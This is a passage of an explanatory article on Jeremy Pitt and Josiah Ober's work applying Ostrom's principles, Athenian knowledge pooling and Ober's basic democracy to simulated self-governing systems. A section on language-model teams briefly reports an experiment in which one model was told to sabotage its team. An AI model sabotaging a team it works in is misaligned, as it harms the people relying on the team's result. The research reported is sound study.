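# Jeremy Pitt and Josiah Ober on democracy by design and self-organised collective governance

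## Pitt, Ober and the problem of systems that write their own rules

Jeremy Pitt is a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and Josiah Ober is a historian and political scientist at Stanford University. Since about 2017 they have worked together on how a group of people and computer programs can govern itself, under rules the group writes and rewrites, without a few members gaining control. Their central proposal, set out in *Democracy by Design* (2018), is that engineers who build such systems should treat democratic self-government as a requirement from the start.

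Pitt brought the method of his book *Self-Organising Multi-Agent Systems*, which Imperial College London describes as a way of turning theories from economics and politics into rules that a computer can execute. Ober brought a long study of classical Athens and a theory of "basic democracy", by which he means collective and limited self-government by citizens, considered apart from liberal values such as rights.

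They apply these ideas to socio-technical systems, which consist of people, their organisation and the technology they use to interact. In a self-governing system, members make, change, apply and enforce their own rules without an outside authority.

### A village that shares its electricity

Pitt's usual example is a community energy system. In *Interactional Justice for Sustainable Management of Common-Pool Resources*, Pitt and Ada Diaconescu, a computer scientist at Télécom ParisTech, describe a version in which neighbouring houses each have solar panels or a small wind turbine, and some have batteries. On a bright day a house generates more than it can use and must either store the surplus, which is expensive, or burn it off, which is wasteful. On a dull day it generates too little. So the houses connect, put their surplus into a shared store and draw on it when they need to.

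The electricity in the store is a common-pool resource, a stock that members add to, draw from and can exhaust. Street lighting is different, because one person's use of a lamp doesn't reduce the light available to others. The store's members are agents, meaning people or programs that choose their own actions, such as a resident or the software that negotiates when the washing machine will run. In Pitt and Ober's simulations, every agent is a program.

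Sharing creates an awkward incentive. Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Sustainability*, a lecture from the course that Pitt and his Imperial colleague Asimina Mertzani teach on self-governing systems, express it as a game. Each of n households holds R units and decides how many of them, p, to contribute. Household i ends up with

U_i = (a/n) × (sum of all contributions) + b × (R_i − p_i), where a > b and a/n < b.

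The first term is an equal share of the pool's value, and the second is the value of what the household kept. Take four households with one unit each, a = 2 and b = 1. If all four contribute, each ends with 2, and if nobody does, each ends with 1. But if one household keeps its unit while the other three contribute, it gets 2.5 and they get 1.5 each. A household always ends with 0.5 more by keeping its unit, whatever its neighbours do, so four purely selfish households all end with 1.

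Pitt's simulations use a longer version with many rounds. In each round a household learns how much electricity it has generated and how much it needs, contributes some, demands an amount, receives an allocation and takes electricity out. It can cheat by contributing less than it generated, demanding more than it needs, or taking more than its allocation. Drawing electricity from the battery is a physical event, and the wiring doesn't limit it to the allocation. The allocation exists only because the members agree that an announcement by a particular person or program counts as one.

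Agreements of this kind make up an institution, a set of rules and roles that settles who may do what and how the rules can change. In the village, one role might be allocator, and one rule might fix the method of allocation, such as equal rations, taking turns or smallest demand first. Other rules govern how members choose the method and fill the role, and constitutional rules above those govern how members may change the whole arrangement. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober (2025), in *Self-governing systems*, stress that such rules, unlike physical laws, can be broken and sometimes have to be. A family that overdraws in a cold week to keep a medical device running breaks the rationing rule, but also shows the neighbours that the rule lacks an exception for such cases.

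### Ostrom's eight principles, and two weak points

The selfish outcome of the game has well-known relatives. The economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interested people in all but small groups will not act for the common interest unless something compels or induces them to. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that users of an open resource will deplete it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom accepted that both results follow from their assumptions, and asked how often the assumptions hold. In extensive fieldwork she found communities that had kept shared resources going for generations, and others that had failed. The lasting institutions had eight features in common, and the failures lacked at least one of them. She recast the features as principles for designing new institutions. In village terms:

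1. It is clear which households belong and which electricity they share.
2. The rules for paying in and drawing out fit local conditions, such as a winter with little sun.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check the store and the members' conduct, and they answer to the members.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
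6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities do not challenge the members' right to devise their own institutions.
8. Larger systems consist of smaller ones in layers, as a district might consist of villages.

Pitt and two earlier collaborators, Schaumeier and Artikis, wrote the first six of Ostrom's principles as logic programs in 2012 and tested them on simulated agents. The more of the principles a simulated institution contained, the more likely it was to keep its members and its resource. This result is encouraging for software, though the researchers had specified the game themselves. The evidence for people is still Ostrom's fieldwork. Pitt and Mertzani note that a later review of many studies confirmed it with only minor qualification.

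Pitt's work with Ober starts from a weakness in this list. Two of the principles protect self-determination by giving members a part in changing the rules and by keeping outsiders from overriding them, but both can be met formally and still fail in practice.

A system that writes its own rules can be taken over by a few of its members. Suppose three neighbours with spare evenings and some technical skill come to every village meeting, while the rest stay at home. The three fill the official roles, then pass a rule that gives role-holders electricity first. The village now runs for their benefit, even though everyone else still has the right to take part.

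The second can fail from outside, and Pitt and Diaconescu see an example in Europe's smart meters. Governments imposed the meters, external organisations control them, and households do not own them and cannot connect their own programs to them. A village with such meters could vote on how to share its power but be unable to carry out the result. Their account is more a polemic than a survey of national programmes, and an outside authority may have decent reasons to intervene, such as keeping the grid safe. Pitt and Mertzani treat the matter as a trade-off between internal regulation and external rules. The natural remedy for a clique is also a regulator strong enough to remove it, but such a regulator can overrule the members too.

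### Free enough to adapt, restricted enough to hold

A group that no outsider will rescue has to rely on its own rules. Pitt, Ober and Diaconescu (2017), in *Knowledge management processes and design principles for self-governing socio-technical systems*, describe the resulting dilemma. The rules must be flexible enough for people with shared values to pursue their common purposes as circumstances change, but restricted enough that a faction cannot use the power to change the rules against everyone else.

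Either extreme would ruin the village. The founders might adopt equal rations and forbid all amendments. If, some years later, half the houses have electric cars and one resident depends on a dialysis machine, equal rations will no longer suit the members, but they will have no lawful way to change the rule.

Suppose instead that any meeting can change any rule by simple majority. In March the members vote to let experienced allocators serve longer. In June a poorly attended meeting puts the allocators in charge of the agenda. In September another decides that only agenda items may go to a vote. Each change is valid under the rules in force at the time, but after September nobody can reverse any of them without the allocators' consent.

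The sociologist Robert Michels thought this sort of drift was unavoidable. In 1911, after studying socialist parties and trade unions, he formulated the "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that any organisation, however democratic at its founding, degenerates into control by a few who run it in their own interest. The tendency is real. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober cite research showing that participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money, came to be dominated by a minority with the education, time and contacts for complicated procedures. But they do not accept that oligarchy is a law, and class it with hostile neighbours and failures of basic welfare as a threat that a community has to manage. Their whole programme depends on this reading, since no design could prevent oligarchy if the tendency had no exceptions.

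Unrestricted rule change poses a logical problem as well as a political one. In *Nomic*, the philosopher Peter Suber (1982) presented a game in which changing the rules is a move. Players start with some mutable rules, which they can amend by the ordinary procedure, and some immutable ones, which they must first vote unanimously to make mutable. Almost any rule can be changed, and Rule 115 in the *Rules of Nomic* allows even amendments that repeal their own authority. In a later essay, also titled *Nomic*, Suber treats the game as a miniature legal system, because legislatures also make statutes by a process partly set by statute.

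Suber's thesis, in Pitt and Mertzani's wording, is that any rule-based system with unrestricted self-modification will end in paradox, which may be a contradiction or a question with no settled answer. They illustrate it with a six-line program, which can be restated as rules for sharing electricity in a village. A household may draw extra power if it is on the medical list and the medical exemption is in force. It may also draw extra power if it opens a review and the reviewers agree. However, opening a review repeals the exemption, and the reviewers never agree. Whether a household on the medical list can draw extra power therefore depends on the order in which the computer checks these rules, so whoever sets that order decides the outcome. If the computer checks the exemption first, the household can draw extra power. If it starts with the review, the exemption is repealed and the review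 fails, so the household cannot draw extra power under either rule.

Pitt and Mertzani leave open whether every self-organising system must run into such trouble. Nomic suggests a partial protection, which is to prevent the ordinary procedure from changing some rules. Ober's theory includes this protection as "entrenchment". The 2017 paper instead proposes adding open and transparent ways of pooling knowledge, modelled on those of Athens, to Ostrom's institutions.

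### Two tools: random networks and the Gini index

A clique has an easier time when the people who lose by it never compare notes, so a simulation needs some picture of who talks to whom. Pitt and Ober use a random network, written G = ⟨A, p⟩. A is the set of agents, and the program links each possible pair of them with probability p. (This p has nothing to do with the contributions in the energy game.)

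Four households form six possible pairs. At p = 1 all six links exist. At p = 0.25 there are 1.5 links on average, and about 18 per cent of the time there are none, so each household can judge the system only by its own experience. Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Constitutional Choice*, report simulations at p = 1.00, 0.25 and 0.15. With 30 agents, p = 0.15 gives each agent between four and five contacts on average. Real villages are less random than these networks, because people tend to befriend those who resemble them.

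The Gini index measures how unequally a group shares something, such as electricity or, in the simulations of civic participation, official roles. It is the sum of the absolute differences between every pair of members, with each pair counted twice, divided by 2n²μ, where n is the number of members and μ is the average amount. If four households divide twelve weeks of duty as allocator into 6, 4, 2 and 0, the six differences add up to 20, or 40 when counted twice. The divisor is 2 × 16 × 3 = 96, so the index is 0.42.

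An index value of zero normally means perfect equality. Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Knowledge Management*, subtract the index from one, so in their formula 1 means equality and lower values mean more inequality.

| Weeks of duty for the four households | Usual Gini index | One minus the index |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 6, 4, 2, 0 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 7, 3, 1, 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 12, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

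The usual index cannot exceed 0.75 for a group of four, and this maximum approaches 1 as the group grows. The two middle rows have the same score, although in one of them a single household holds the post more than half the time. The index also does not distinguish a household that refused its turn from one that the others shut out, and a designer who wants to prevent oligarchy would need to know which had happened.

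### The joint work in order

- 2017: Pitt, Ober and Diaconescu proposed eight design principles for managing knowledge in self-governing systems.
- 2018: Pitt and Ober presented "Democracy by Design" in Trento in September. In the same month, with Cardoso and Hart, they published an algorithm for relevant expertise aggregation, Ober's procedure for combining the judgement of experts in several fields with a decision by the whole body.
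- 2019: Kurka, Pitt and Ober (2019), in *Knowledge Management for Self-Organised Resource Allocation*, put three of the 2017 principles into working form and tested them in simulations of a common-pool resource.
- 2019: Pitt, Kurka and Ober, in *Towards Computational Comparative Politics*, proposed a field of that name, which would express political institutions as algorithms in order to compare how they develop.
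- 2025: Pitt, Mertzani and Ober published "Self-governing systems" in August, extending the work to groups in which people and AI agents govern together.

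## How Athenian methods of pooling knowledge became algorithms

The Athenian part of this programme comes from Ober's work as a historian. Athens was a direct democracy from 508 BC until late in the fourth century BC, apart from two short spells of oligarchy. In *Epistemic democracy in classical Athens*, Ober argues that the city outperformed more than 1,000 other Greek city-states at least partly because it organised useful knowledge better than they did.

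His evidence includes two composite scores. One measures state capacity by military activity, public building and domestic programmes. The other measures democracy by the share of adult men with full participation rights, the people's power over policy and the authority of law. The two scores are strongly correlated, and the city's capacity was considerably lower before and after the democratic era.

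No one person knows everything a city needs to know, so its people have to pool their knowledge. Ober points out that a city has to combine expertise in strategy, shipbuilding, public finance and manpower to meet an attack by sea. The next year's emergency may be a flood, which calls for different expertise, so no fixed panel of experts could handle every emergency.

### Aggregation, alignment and codification

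Knowledge aggregation means combining what a group's members know to reach a collective decision. In Ober's account, it has three requirements. First, people need an incentive to share, since they can often benefit by keeping valuable knowledge to themselves. In a culture as competitive as that of Greece, public honours could serve as this incentive instead of money. Second, communication has to be easy, because the harder it is for people to pass on what they know, the larger the reward they will want. Third, decision-makers have to set aside irrelevant information as well as false information. Experienced Athenians learned whom to trust on which subject. Plato's Socrates remarks that the Assembly refused to listen to non-experts when it discussed shipbuilding.

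Ober's main example is the Council of 500, which prepared the Assembly's agenda and ran daily administration. The Athenians filled it by lottery and rotated its members, so men from all over the territory served together. Prasiai, a village on the east coast, had perhaps 180 to 200 citizens. They knew one another well, and most of a man's friends were also friends with each other. News travels fast in a network like that, but little comes in from outside. Serving on the Council put villagers in touch with strangers who knew different things, and gave them social reasons to share what they knew.

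Members still have to act together after they make a decision, and Ober calls this alignment. Pitt and Diaconescu take four mechanisms from Ober's account, and each has a counterpart in the village that shares electricity. Suppose the households have agreed to cut demand at six in the evening.

- First choice: one household switches off its heater and the others copy it.
- Informed leader: the members follow the resident who has the best forecast of supply.
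- Rule-following: everyone knows the rule, expects the others to keep it, and so keeps it too.
- Commitment-following: each household visibly programs its heater in advance, so the others can rely on it. The Athenian equivalent was to turn up for battle with weapons and armour.

Codification means recording what worked. The Athenians wrote laws and decrees that were stable enough for people to plan around but could still be amended. Pitt and Diaconescu represent the whole process as two loops. In the inner loop, members aggregate knowledge and align their actions under the existing rules, for instance to share tonight's electricity. In the outer loop, they use the same two steps to change the rules. A clique that controls what members hear can therefore distort both how they act under the rules and how they change them.

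### Other explanations for Athenian success

Besides its institutions, Athens had the advantages of silver mines at Laurion, worked by slaves, and, in the fifth century, tribute from subject allies. Pitt and Mertzani describe the rival cities as roughly equal to Athens in territory, population density, culture and minerals, but that can only be true of a few large rivals, and hardly any Greek city had silver on the scale of Laurion. Success may also have produced democracy, because a city that needs poor men to row its warships has a reason to give them political rights. The drop in capacity after the democratic era followed the Macedonian conquest, which ended both Athenian independence and the democracy.

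Ober has a fair answer to the argument that Athens succeeded because of its empire. Athens lost its empire in 404 BC, yet he ranks it first for the whole period from about 500 to 325 BC, and poorer and rural citizens took a larger part in government in the fourth century than in the fifth. He also rejects the idea that a hidden elite was in charge. Leaders came from rich and educated families, but they kept their influence only while they delivered public benefits. None of this answers the argument that Athens succeeded because of its silver. Ober himself accepts that one city cannot prove a general model, and he attributes the disastrous Sicilian expedition of 415–413 BC to a failure of knowledge. That may well be right, but a theory that explains victories by good knowledge and defeats by bad knowledge is hard to test on a single case.

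The citizens were about 30,000 adult native men. Women, slaves and resident foreigners had no vote. Ober concedes that the citizen body was not diverse in religion, ethnicity or gender, but argues that it was diverse in wealth, geography and occupation. That diversity explains Athens' lead over rival cities reasonably well, since they excluded the same groups. But his argument also implies that Athens wasted a great deal of knowledge by excluding these groups, and slave labour probably helped free citizens' time for politics.

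An engineer can borrow the mechanisms without settling the history, provided that they work in software.

### From private experience to shared opinion

Pitt uses "interactional justice" to mean members' collective judgement of how fair their institution is. Each agent assesses how the institution has treated it, the agents combine their assessments, and an unfavourable result prompts them to reorganise the institution.

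In their course *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, which includes a lecture on knowledge management, Pitt and Mertzani (2024) give each agent three scores for the assessment. Utility rises with the electricity the agent receives, but electricity beyond its need counts for less, and a shortfall carries an extra penalty. Satisfaction rises after a round that meets the agent's need and falls after one that doesn't. The fairness score compares the actual allocation with rankings the agent considers legitimate, such as how much each member has contributed or how often each has held a role. If contribution ranks three households A, B, C and the allocator ranks them A, C, B, the two orders agree on two of the three pairs, which gives 0.67.

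Agents send these scores to their contacts. Each agent then calculates a private view, μ, between 0 and 1. It bases μ on its own scores and on how equal the scores are across its circle, measured as one minus the Gini index.

The agents now discuss the institution. Pitt devised this part with an earlier collaborator, Ramirez-Cano, in 2006. Agent i states an opinion o_i, which starts at its private view, and gives each contact j a weight w_ij that expresses its confidence in j. It also gives itself a weight, and all its weights add up to 1. In each round it does three calculations:

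new o_i = sum over j of (w_ij × o_j)

a_ij = 1 − |o_j − μ_i| / max(μ_i, 1 − μ_i)

new w_ij = w_ij × (1 + a_ij) / sum over k of (w_ik × (1 + a_ik))

The first is a weighted average of the opinions agent i has heard, including its own. The second gives i's affinity to j, which is 1 when j's stated opinion matches i's private view and 0 when the two are as far apart as the scale allows. The third raises the weight of contacts who agree with i and rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again.

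Take a household that privately rates the allocation at 0.8. It has two neighbours, who rate it at 0.7 and 0.2.

| Whose opinion | Opinion | Old weight | Affinity | Old weight × (1 + affinity) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The household's own | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Neighbour A's | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.469 | 0.26 |
| Neighbour B's | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.18 |

The new opinion is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.625. The household trusts B less than before but still takes B's opinion into account. In a "bounded confidence" model it might ignore B, because opinions beyond a certain distance have no effect. If the neighbours repeat their opinions in the next round, the household's stated opinion falls to 0.57, while its private view stays at 0.8. An agent can thus end up endorsing a verdict that it doesn't privately share. The same happens in reverse when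 a badly treated agent has contented neighbours.

### When the group accepts a corrupt allocator

Pitt and Mertzani ran this procedure with 30 agents in a sparse random network (p = 0.15). Every agent generated less electricity than it needed. The agents went through 100 rounds of allocation and 50 rounds of opinion formation under six methods: smallest demand first, largest demand first, taking turns, equal rations, role-holders first, and random order.

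None of the six produced a distribution that the agents individually considered fair, but the agents could collectively come to regard the outcome as satisfactory if it was the same for everyone. This is partly because Pitt and Mertzani gave the agents value judgements about how equal the scores were, so the agents would tend to accept a shortage that affected everybody.

When they added a corrupt allocator who favoured a clique, the agents could not distinguish this favouritism from one of the simple methods, and discussion still pulled the group towards the view that everyone was getting the same. Most agents go short under an honest allocator too, because there is so little to go round, and an agent's four or five contacts are a small sample. Agents with high self-confidence were less likely to drift towards "satisfactory", and comparing experiences could strengthen that confidence.

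Links between agents made a large difference. A clique whose members were all linked to each other gained more control and could take more than its share with apparent impunity. The agents outside it could resist if they were all linked to each other too. Pitt and Mertzani conclude that an oligarchy benefits from keeping outsiders divided and offering them "bread and circuses". Linking everyone is demanding, though, and villagers would want to know how many fewer links would be enough.

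These findings are a problem for the third step of interactional justice. Pitt hopes a self-governing system can behave like the philosopher John Rawls's "well-ordered society", which reforms its institutions when they stop being just. If the victims of a clique collectively report that they are satisfied, nothing triggers the reform.

Kurka and colleagues reported more encouraging experimental results in 2019. They report robust solutions for how agents perceive fairness, decide on an allocation and punish violations, with a fair distribution of power and "common sense" in the handling of broken rules. In the village, common sense might mean treating the family with the medical device differently from a household that overdraws to heat a swimming pool. They conclude that managing knowledge this way can balance too much freedom to change the rules against too little. The experiments support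 the mechanism but don't show whether residents would agree with the programs' assessments of fairness.

### Letting the whole body use its experts

Opinion formation suits questions such as whether members feel fairly treated, where no member is an expert on how another feels. It suits factual questions much less well, because an agent gives more weight to those who share its private view. An agent that is wrong about fire risk will therefore discount the one engineer who is right.

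The classic argument for majority voting on facts is the Condorcet jury theorem. It assumes that jurors judge independently and that each has the same chance of being right, which is better than half but short of certainty. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than any single juror, and its chance approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a jury of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, and in a jury of 101 about 98 per cent.

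Both independence and equal competence matter. Jurors who copy each other add little information. And if one member of a three-person jury is right 90 per cent of the time while the other two are right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 79 per cent of the time, so the jury would do better to follow the expert.

In *Democracy's Wisdom*, Ober (2013) derives a method of pooling knowledge, relevant expertise aggregation, from Aristotle and from the way Athens made laws. Aristotle suggested that a crowd can judge better than one person because different people judge different aspects of a matter and together they judge the whole. In Ober's procedure, the members of a group identify the fields that bear on a decision, hear experts in each, and vote based on the experts' reputations and arguments. The voters need only minimal competence, but they must have common interests.

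As a simplified illustration, 20 households have to choose between a larger battery, a diesel generator and a cable to the next village. They hear from an accountant, a fire officer and an engineer, and after each one speaks, they vote on which option is best in that expert's field.

| Field | Battery | Generator | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Fire safety | 8 | 1 | 11 |
| Winter supply | 11 | 6 | 3 |
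| Total | 25 | 19 | 16 |

The battery wins although it leads in only one field. If cost counted double, it would tie with the generator at 31. The result therefore depends heavily on who chooses the fields and their weights, and a clique that lost every vote could still get the outcome it wanted by controlling that choice.

A Condorcet jury votes on a single question set by someone else, and its members don't need to speak to each other. Ostracism worked much like this. Athenians voted without debate on whom to exile, and Ober interprets the vote as a way of pooling many separate guesses about the greatest danger to the city. Deliberation lets a group work out its own options, but it may never reach a decision. In the abstract of his talk *Relevant Expertise Aggregation*, Ober argues that neither approach lets a group both set its own agenda and meet a deadline. His procedure uses discussion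 to set the agenda and a vote to reach a decision on time.

The 2018 algorithm by Pitt, Ober, Cardoso and Hart combines voting with evolutionary computing, in which a program generates many candidate solutions, keeps the better ones and varies them to produce the next batch. This can produce options that no member would have thought of, which is useful when the options are complicated rules for running an energy system.

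### Teams of language models and their experts

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now often work in teams, and researchers can study how these teams use expertise when nobody gives them a procedure. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) put models into teams of four with no assigned roles. The members answered individually and discussed the problem for four rounds, and then a randomly chosen member answered for the team.

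In one task the teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One member, the expert, had NASA's official reasoning. The teams' error was 79 per cent larger than the expert's, and telling them who the expert was did not help (82 per cent). Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

Pappu and colleagues also used five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The last column of the table shows the share of questions that at least one member got right, which is what a team would score if it chose the correct answer whenever a member had it.

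| Test | Team not told who is expert | Team told | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 50% | 54% | 61.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74% | 82% | 88.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 35% | 46.5% |
| MATH-500 | 67% | 73% | 79% |
| MMLU Pro | 85% | 89% | 92.5% |

The largest shortfall is on Humanity's Last Exam, where the uninformed teams scored 37.6 per cent below the last column. In a later version of the paper, Pappu and colleagues put the largest loss at 41.1 per cent. The comparison is harsh because it assumes perfect hindsight about whom to trust on every question, and perhaps no single model comes close to that standard. Pappu and colleagues argue that the teams had more difficulty using experts than finding them. The results of the Moon task support this. The evidence from the five tests is more mixed, because naming the expert closed between a third and just over half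 of the gap.

Judging from the transcripts, the teams seem to have done badly because they compromised with their experts instead of deferring to them. In one discussion, the expert declined to move a heating unit up the list because spacesuits already control temperature, and a non-expert then proposed eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three ranking tasks, teams did worse the more they compromised and better the more they deferred; in the third, the pattern was too weak to be significant. Larger teams also fell further behind their experts. The gap between teams and experts may have changed since then, because the ranking tasks used small, older models, and newer models have overtaken even the strongest in the five tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

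Free discussion does not always dilute expertise. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) describe discussions between language models with an opinion model related to Pitt's, in which agents differ in stubbornness and influence. They found that both change with the question, so a team can outperform a single agent if influence goes to the right members.

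Ober's procedure is one way to give experts more influence, though Pappu and colleagues did not test it. It may also make a group more vulnerable to sabotage. When the researchers told one member to sabotage the team, the results hardly suffered, probably because the others averaged out the saboteur's views just as they averaged out the expert's. Voters who defer to experts lose some of that protection and have to notice for themselves when a reputation is undeserved.

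## Ober's rules against tyranny and their simulation

A group can pool its knowledge well and still lose control of its institutions. Ober's theory of basic democracy deals with this danger. In *Demopolis* (2017), he treats democracy as an answer to the question of who rules and sets aside the question of who deserves what. He asks why the whole citizen body should hold power, instead of a monarch or a few experts, and how it can govern competently.

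### Founding Demopolis

Ober works out the theory through an imagined state called Demopolis. Its founders are ordinary people who are moderately rational, look after their own interests and can reason with each other. They may disagree about religion and morality, but they all want security against attack and other shocks, enough prosperity to pursue plans beyond survival, and a state in which no person or faction monopolises political power. Ober calls this last aim "nontyranny".

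After this founding stage, they agree on three basic rules:

- **Participation:** Every citizen shares the work of government, for instance by voting, paying taxes and helping to enforce the rules. People who are struggling to survive can't do this, so the state has to provide basic welfare.
- **Legislation:** Citizens make further rules by an agreed procedure, and the majority decides when they can't reach consensus. They may delegate authority to representatives, but can take it back.
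- **Entrenchment:** No later rule may make the state insecure, poor or autocratic. A majority may not strip a minority of citizenship, for example.

In the third stage, the citizens make and enforce whatever other rules they want, including rules about rights and distributive justice. Ober leaves these until last because people are likely to disagree about them, and he wants a framework for settling those disagreements without violence.

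The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people can have security only under a sovereign who stands above the law and enforces their agreements. Demopolis has no such enforcer, so its citizens have to act together against anyone who breaks the rules. Each citizen will risk acting only if the others seem likely to join in. Well-publicised rules make it easier to act together. If an allocator in the electricity village stays on after a fixed term, every household can see the breach and knows that the others can see it too.

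Citizens also need a reason to defend each other, which Ober finds in civic dignity. A person has civic dignity when others accept them as fit to take part in public decisions, and loses it when others humiliate them or treat them like a child. In *The Principles of Cyber–Anarcho–Socialism* (2022), an article for the magazine Technology and Society, Pitt adds that tricking citizens into decisions they would not have made had they known the facts damages their dignity. Even selfish citizens have a reason to help a neighbour whom an official treats this way, because the official could do the same to them next.

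People who were not at the founding never agreed to the rules. In civic education, teachers have to explain to them why they should obey the rules and why participation is worth their time. The teaching is based on evidence from history and science, and teachers revise it as the evidence changes. Residents can refuse this education, but then they must either leave or stay without citizenship.

### Minorities without guaranteed rights

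Liberals may object that a majority could persecute a minority if no bill of rights prevents it. They can point to Athens, where a jury convicted Socrates in 399 BC under a law that banned impiety without defining it, and where citizens could ostracise a man, exiling him without accusing him of a crime. Athens also excluded women and slaves, and Carugati and Ober accept in *Athens* that it was not a liberal democracy.

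Ober replies that democracy requires some protections. Citizens who can't speak freely, associate with one another or vote as equals are hardly governing themselves. Basic democracy therefore has to secure political liberty, political equality and civic dignity for every citizen, even if few value these things for their own sake. The entrenchment rule keeps ordinary majorities from removing these protections. Ober also points out that Athens held no ostracism after about 415 BC but remained a democracy for most of the following century, so democracy didn't depend on the practice. The citizens of Demopolis can also add liberal rights in the third stage.

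This is a good reply for people who are already citizens, and it protects them mainly in their public role. Ober accepts that a basic democracy could establish a state religion, refuse to tolerate others and make religious conformity a condition of citizenship. His arguments against such exclusion are practical. A state that excludes people can't use what they know, and may become unstable if it can't justify the exclusion. A religious dissenter would therefore depend on the majority's view of its own interests, which is weaker protection than a right. Ober prefers liberal democracy, and offers basic democracy as a foundation for it or for other kinds of society.

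### Sharing official roles in SimDemopolis

In 2018, Pitt and Ober turned the thought experiment into a computer simulation called SimDemopolis. According to Pitt and Mertzani's lecture *Constitutional Choice*, agents in a random network play many rounds of a resource-sharing game like the one in the electricity village, and occasionally apply rules about how the group governs itself. The agents can change some of these rules by the ordinary procedure but not others, as in Suber's Nomic.

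The first experiments test whether the participation rule can prevent oligarchy. Ober requires citizens to share "in one way or another" in making, adjudicating and enforcing the rules. This is too vague to program, so Pitt and Mertzani interpret it as "equally" and measure the distribution of official roles with the Gini index. The agents apply the rule by forming opinions and voting. The simulated rule is stricter than Ober's, because a citizen who votes and pays taxes but never holds office would satisfy his rule but could fail the simulated one.

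Equality of this kind also takes time to appear. If 20 agents fill three posts, the usual Gini index after one round is 0.85, even if nobody has done anything wrong. It falls to zero only when all 20 have served equally often. A designer therefore has to decide how many rounds to count before treating inequality as a warning sign.

Pitt and Mertzani ran the experiment at p = 1.00, 0.25 and 0.15, apparently with 20 agents over 60 rounds. With 20 agents, each has 19 contacts at p = 1.00, about five on average at p = 0.25 and about three at p = 0.15. At p = 0.15, about one agent in 20 has no contacts. Pitt and Mertzani call the outcome "quasi-stable", which suggests that equal sharing can last but needs continual correction. They also consider the effect of connectivity consistent with the federal side of Athenian democracy, in which local communities took part in a larger state.

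In the next experiment, some agents try to get around the rule. An agent may refuse to accept a role, which saves it effort. If enough agents do this, the few who remain willing become an oligarchy by default. An agent may also refuse to give up a role, which produces an oligarchy by intention. Pitt and Mertzani compared the time agents spent in a role in ten runs without a "minor claims" procedure and ten with one. The procedure deals with small breaches, much as a small-claims court does, so the group doesn't need to reorganise its whole constitution whenever an agent keeps a role too long.

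They found that more links between agents create more opportunities for misconduct but also make others more likely to observe it. So a village can't assume that putting everyone in touch will by itself reduce cheating. The Gini index is little help here either, because refusing a role and keeping one too long can produce the same score.

The participation rule is least effective against a well-connected agent. In the third experiment, the agent with the most links reappoints itself as director and gives the other roles to its own contacts. Pitt and Mertzani conclude that the participation rule alone can neither prevent nor remedy this. Agents outside this group cannot even detect it unless they are connected to each other.

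By a rough calculation, the best-connected agent in a random network of 20 agents at p = 0.25 will typically have about eight contacts. A director in that position could rotate the other posts among these eight, and the remaining eleven agents would never serve. A member who looked only at how often the posts changed hands would see nothing wrong. The danger may be greater among people, because real social networks often contain a few members with far more contacts than anyone would have in a random network.

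### The delegation game

A large group can't decide everything together, so Ober allows citizens to delegate authority, but a representative may then become an autocrat. Pitt and Mertzani model this risk as a game in which the representative first chooses whether to follow the rules, and the citizens then decide whether to revoke that authority.

| Representative's choice | Citizens' choice | Representative gets | Citizens get |
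|---|---|---|---|
| Violate | Revoke | 0 | 1 |
| Violate | Do not revoke | 5 | 0 |
| Comply | Revoke | −3 | −3 |
| Comply | Do not revoke | 1 | 2 |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. After a violation, the citizens get 1 if they revoke and 0 if they don't, so they revoke. After compliance, they get 2 if they leave the representative in place and −3 if they revoke, so they don't revoke. A representative who foresees this expects 0 from violating and 1 from complying, and therefore complies. This is also the best outcome available to the citizens.

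This solution depends on the citizens always knowing what the representative did. Pitt and Mertzani do not calculate how reliable detection has to be, but their payoffs imply an answer. Suppose the citizens detect a violation with probability d, and revoke only when they detect one. The representative's average payoff from violating is then

d × 0 + (1 − d) × 5 = 5(1 − d).

Complying gives the representative 1, so violating gives more on average when 5(1 − d) > 1, or when d is below 0.8. Violating yields an average of 1.5 if the citizens catch seven violations in ten (d = 0.7), but only 0.5 if they catch nine in ten.

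Citizens who knew that detection was poor would expect cheating and might dismiss every representative, with or without evidence. This would not solve the problem, because a representative who expects dismissal anyway does better by violating (a payoff of 0) than by complying (−3). The citizens would then get 1 instead of the 2 they receive from an honest representative.

Changing the payoffs works better. A penalty that reduced the payoff for a detected violation from 0 to −5 would lower the threshold from 80 to 40 per cent. Public honours that raised the reward for compliance from 1 to 3 would have the same effect. This fits Ober's view that a democracy can use honours to make ambitious people useful without letting them dominate.

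In the simulation, Pitt and Mertzani tracked the representative's probability of violating, the inequality of the agents' utility and the percentage of yes votes. Inequality seems to be the warning sign, but it may be unreliable, because agents in the interactional justice experiments could not distinguish a corrupt allocator from a simple allocation method. Members could find it hard to reach 80 per cent detection if they can judge only from their own allocations.

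Immutable rules can make detection easier. Pitt and Mertzani conclude that fixed rules for enacting and repealing other rules, which they call "bright lines", restrain the tendency towards autocracy. Villagers will find it easier to agree that an allocator cancelled an election than to agree on whether an allocation was fair.

Pitt and Mertzani illustrate the lack of such a line with an act of parliament from an invented republic, Absurdistan. The act lets a minister make any regulations the minister considers appropriate, except ones that raise taxes, apply retrospectively or create certain crimes. But it also lets the regulations do anything an act of parliament could do, including modify the act itself, so the minister could begin by deleting the exceptions.

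### MalDemopolis: voting on who is a citizen

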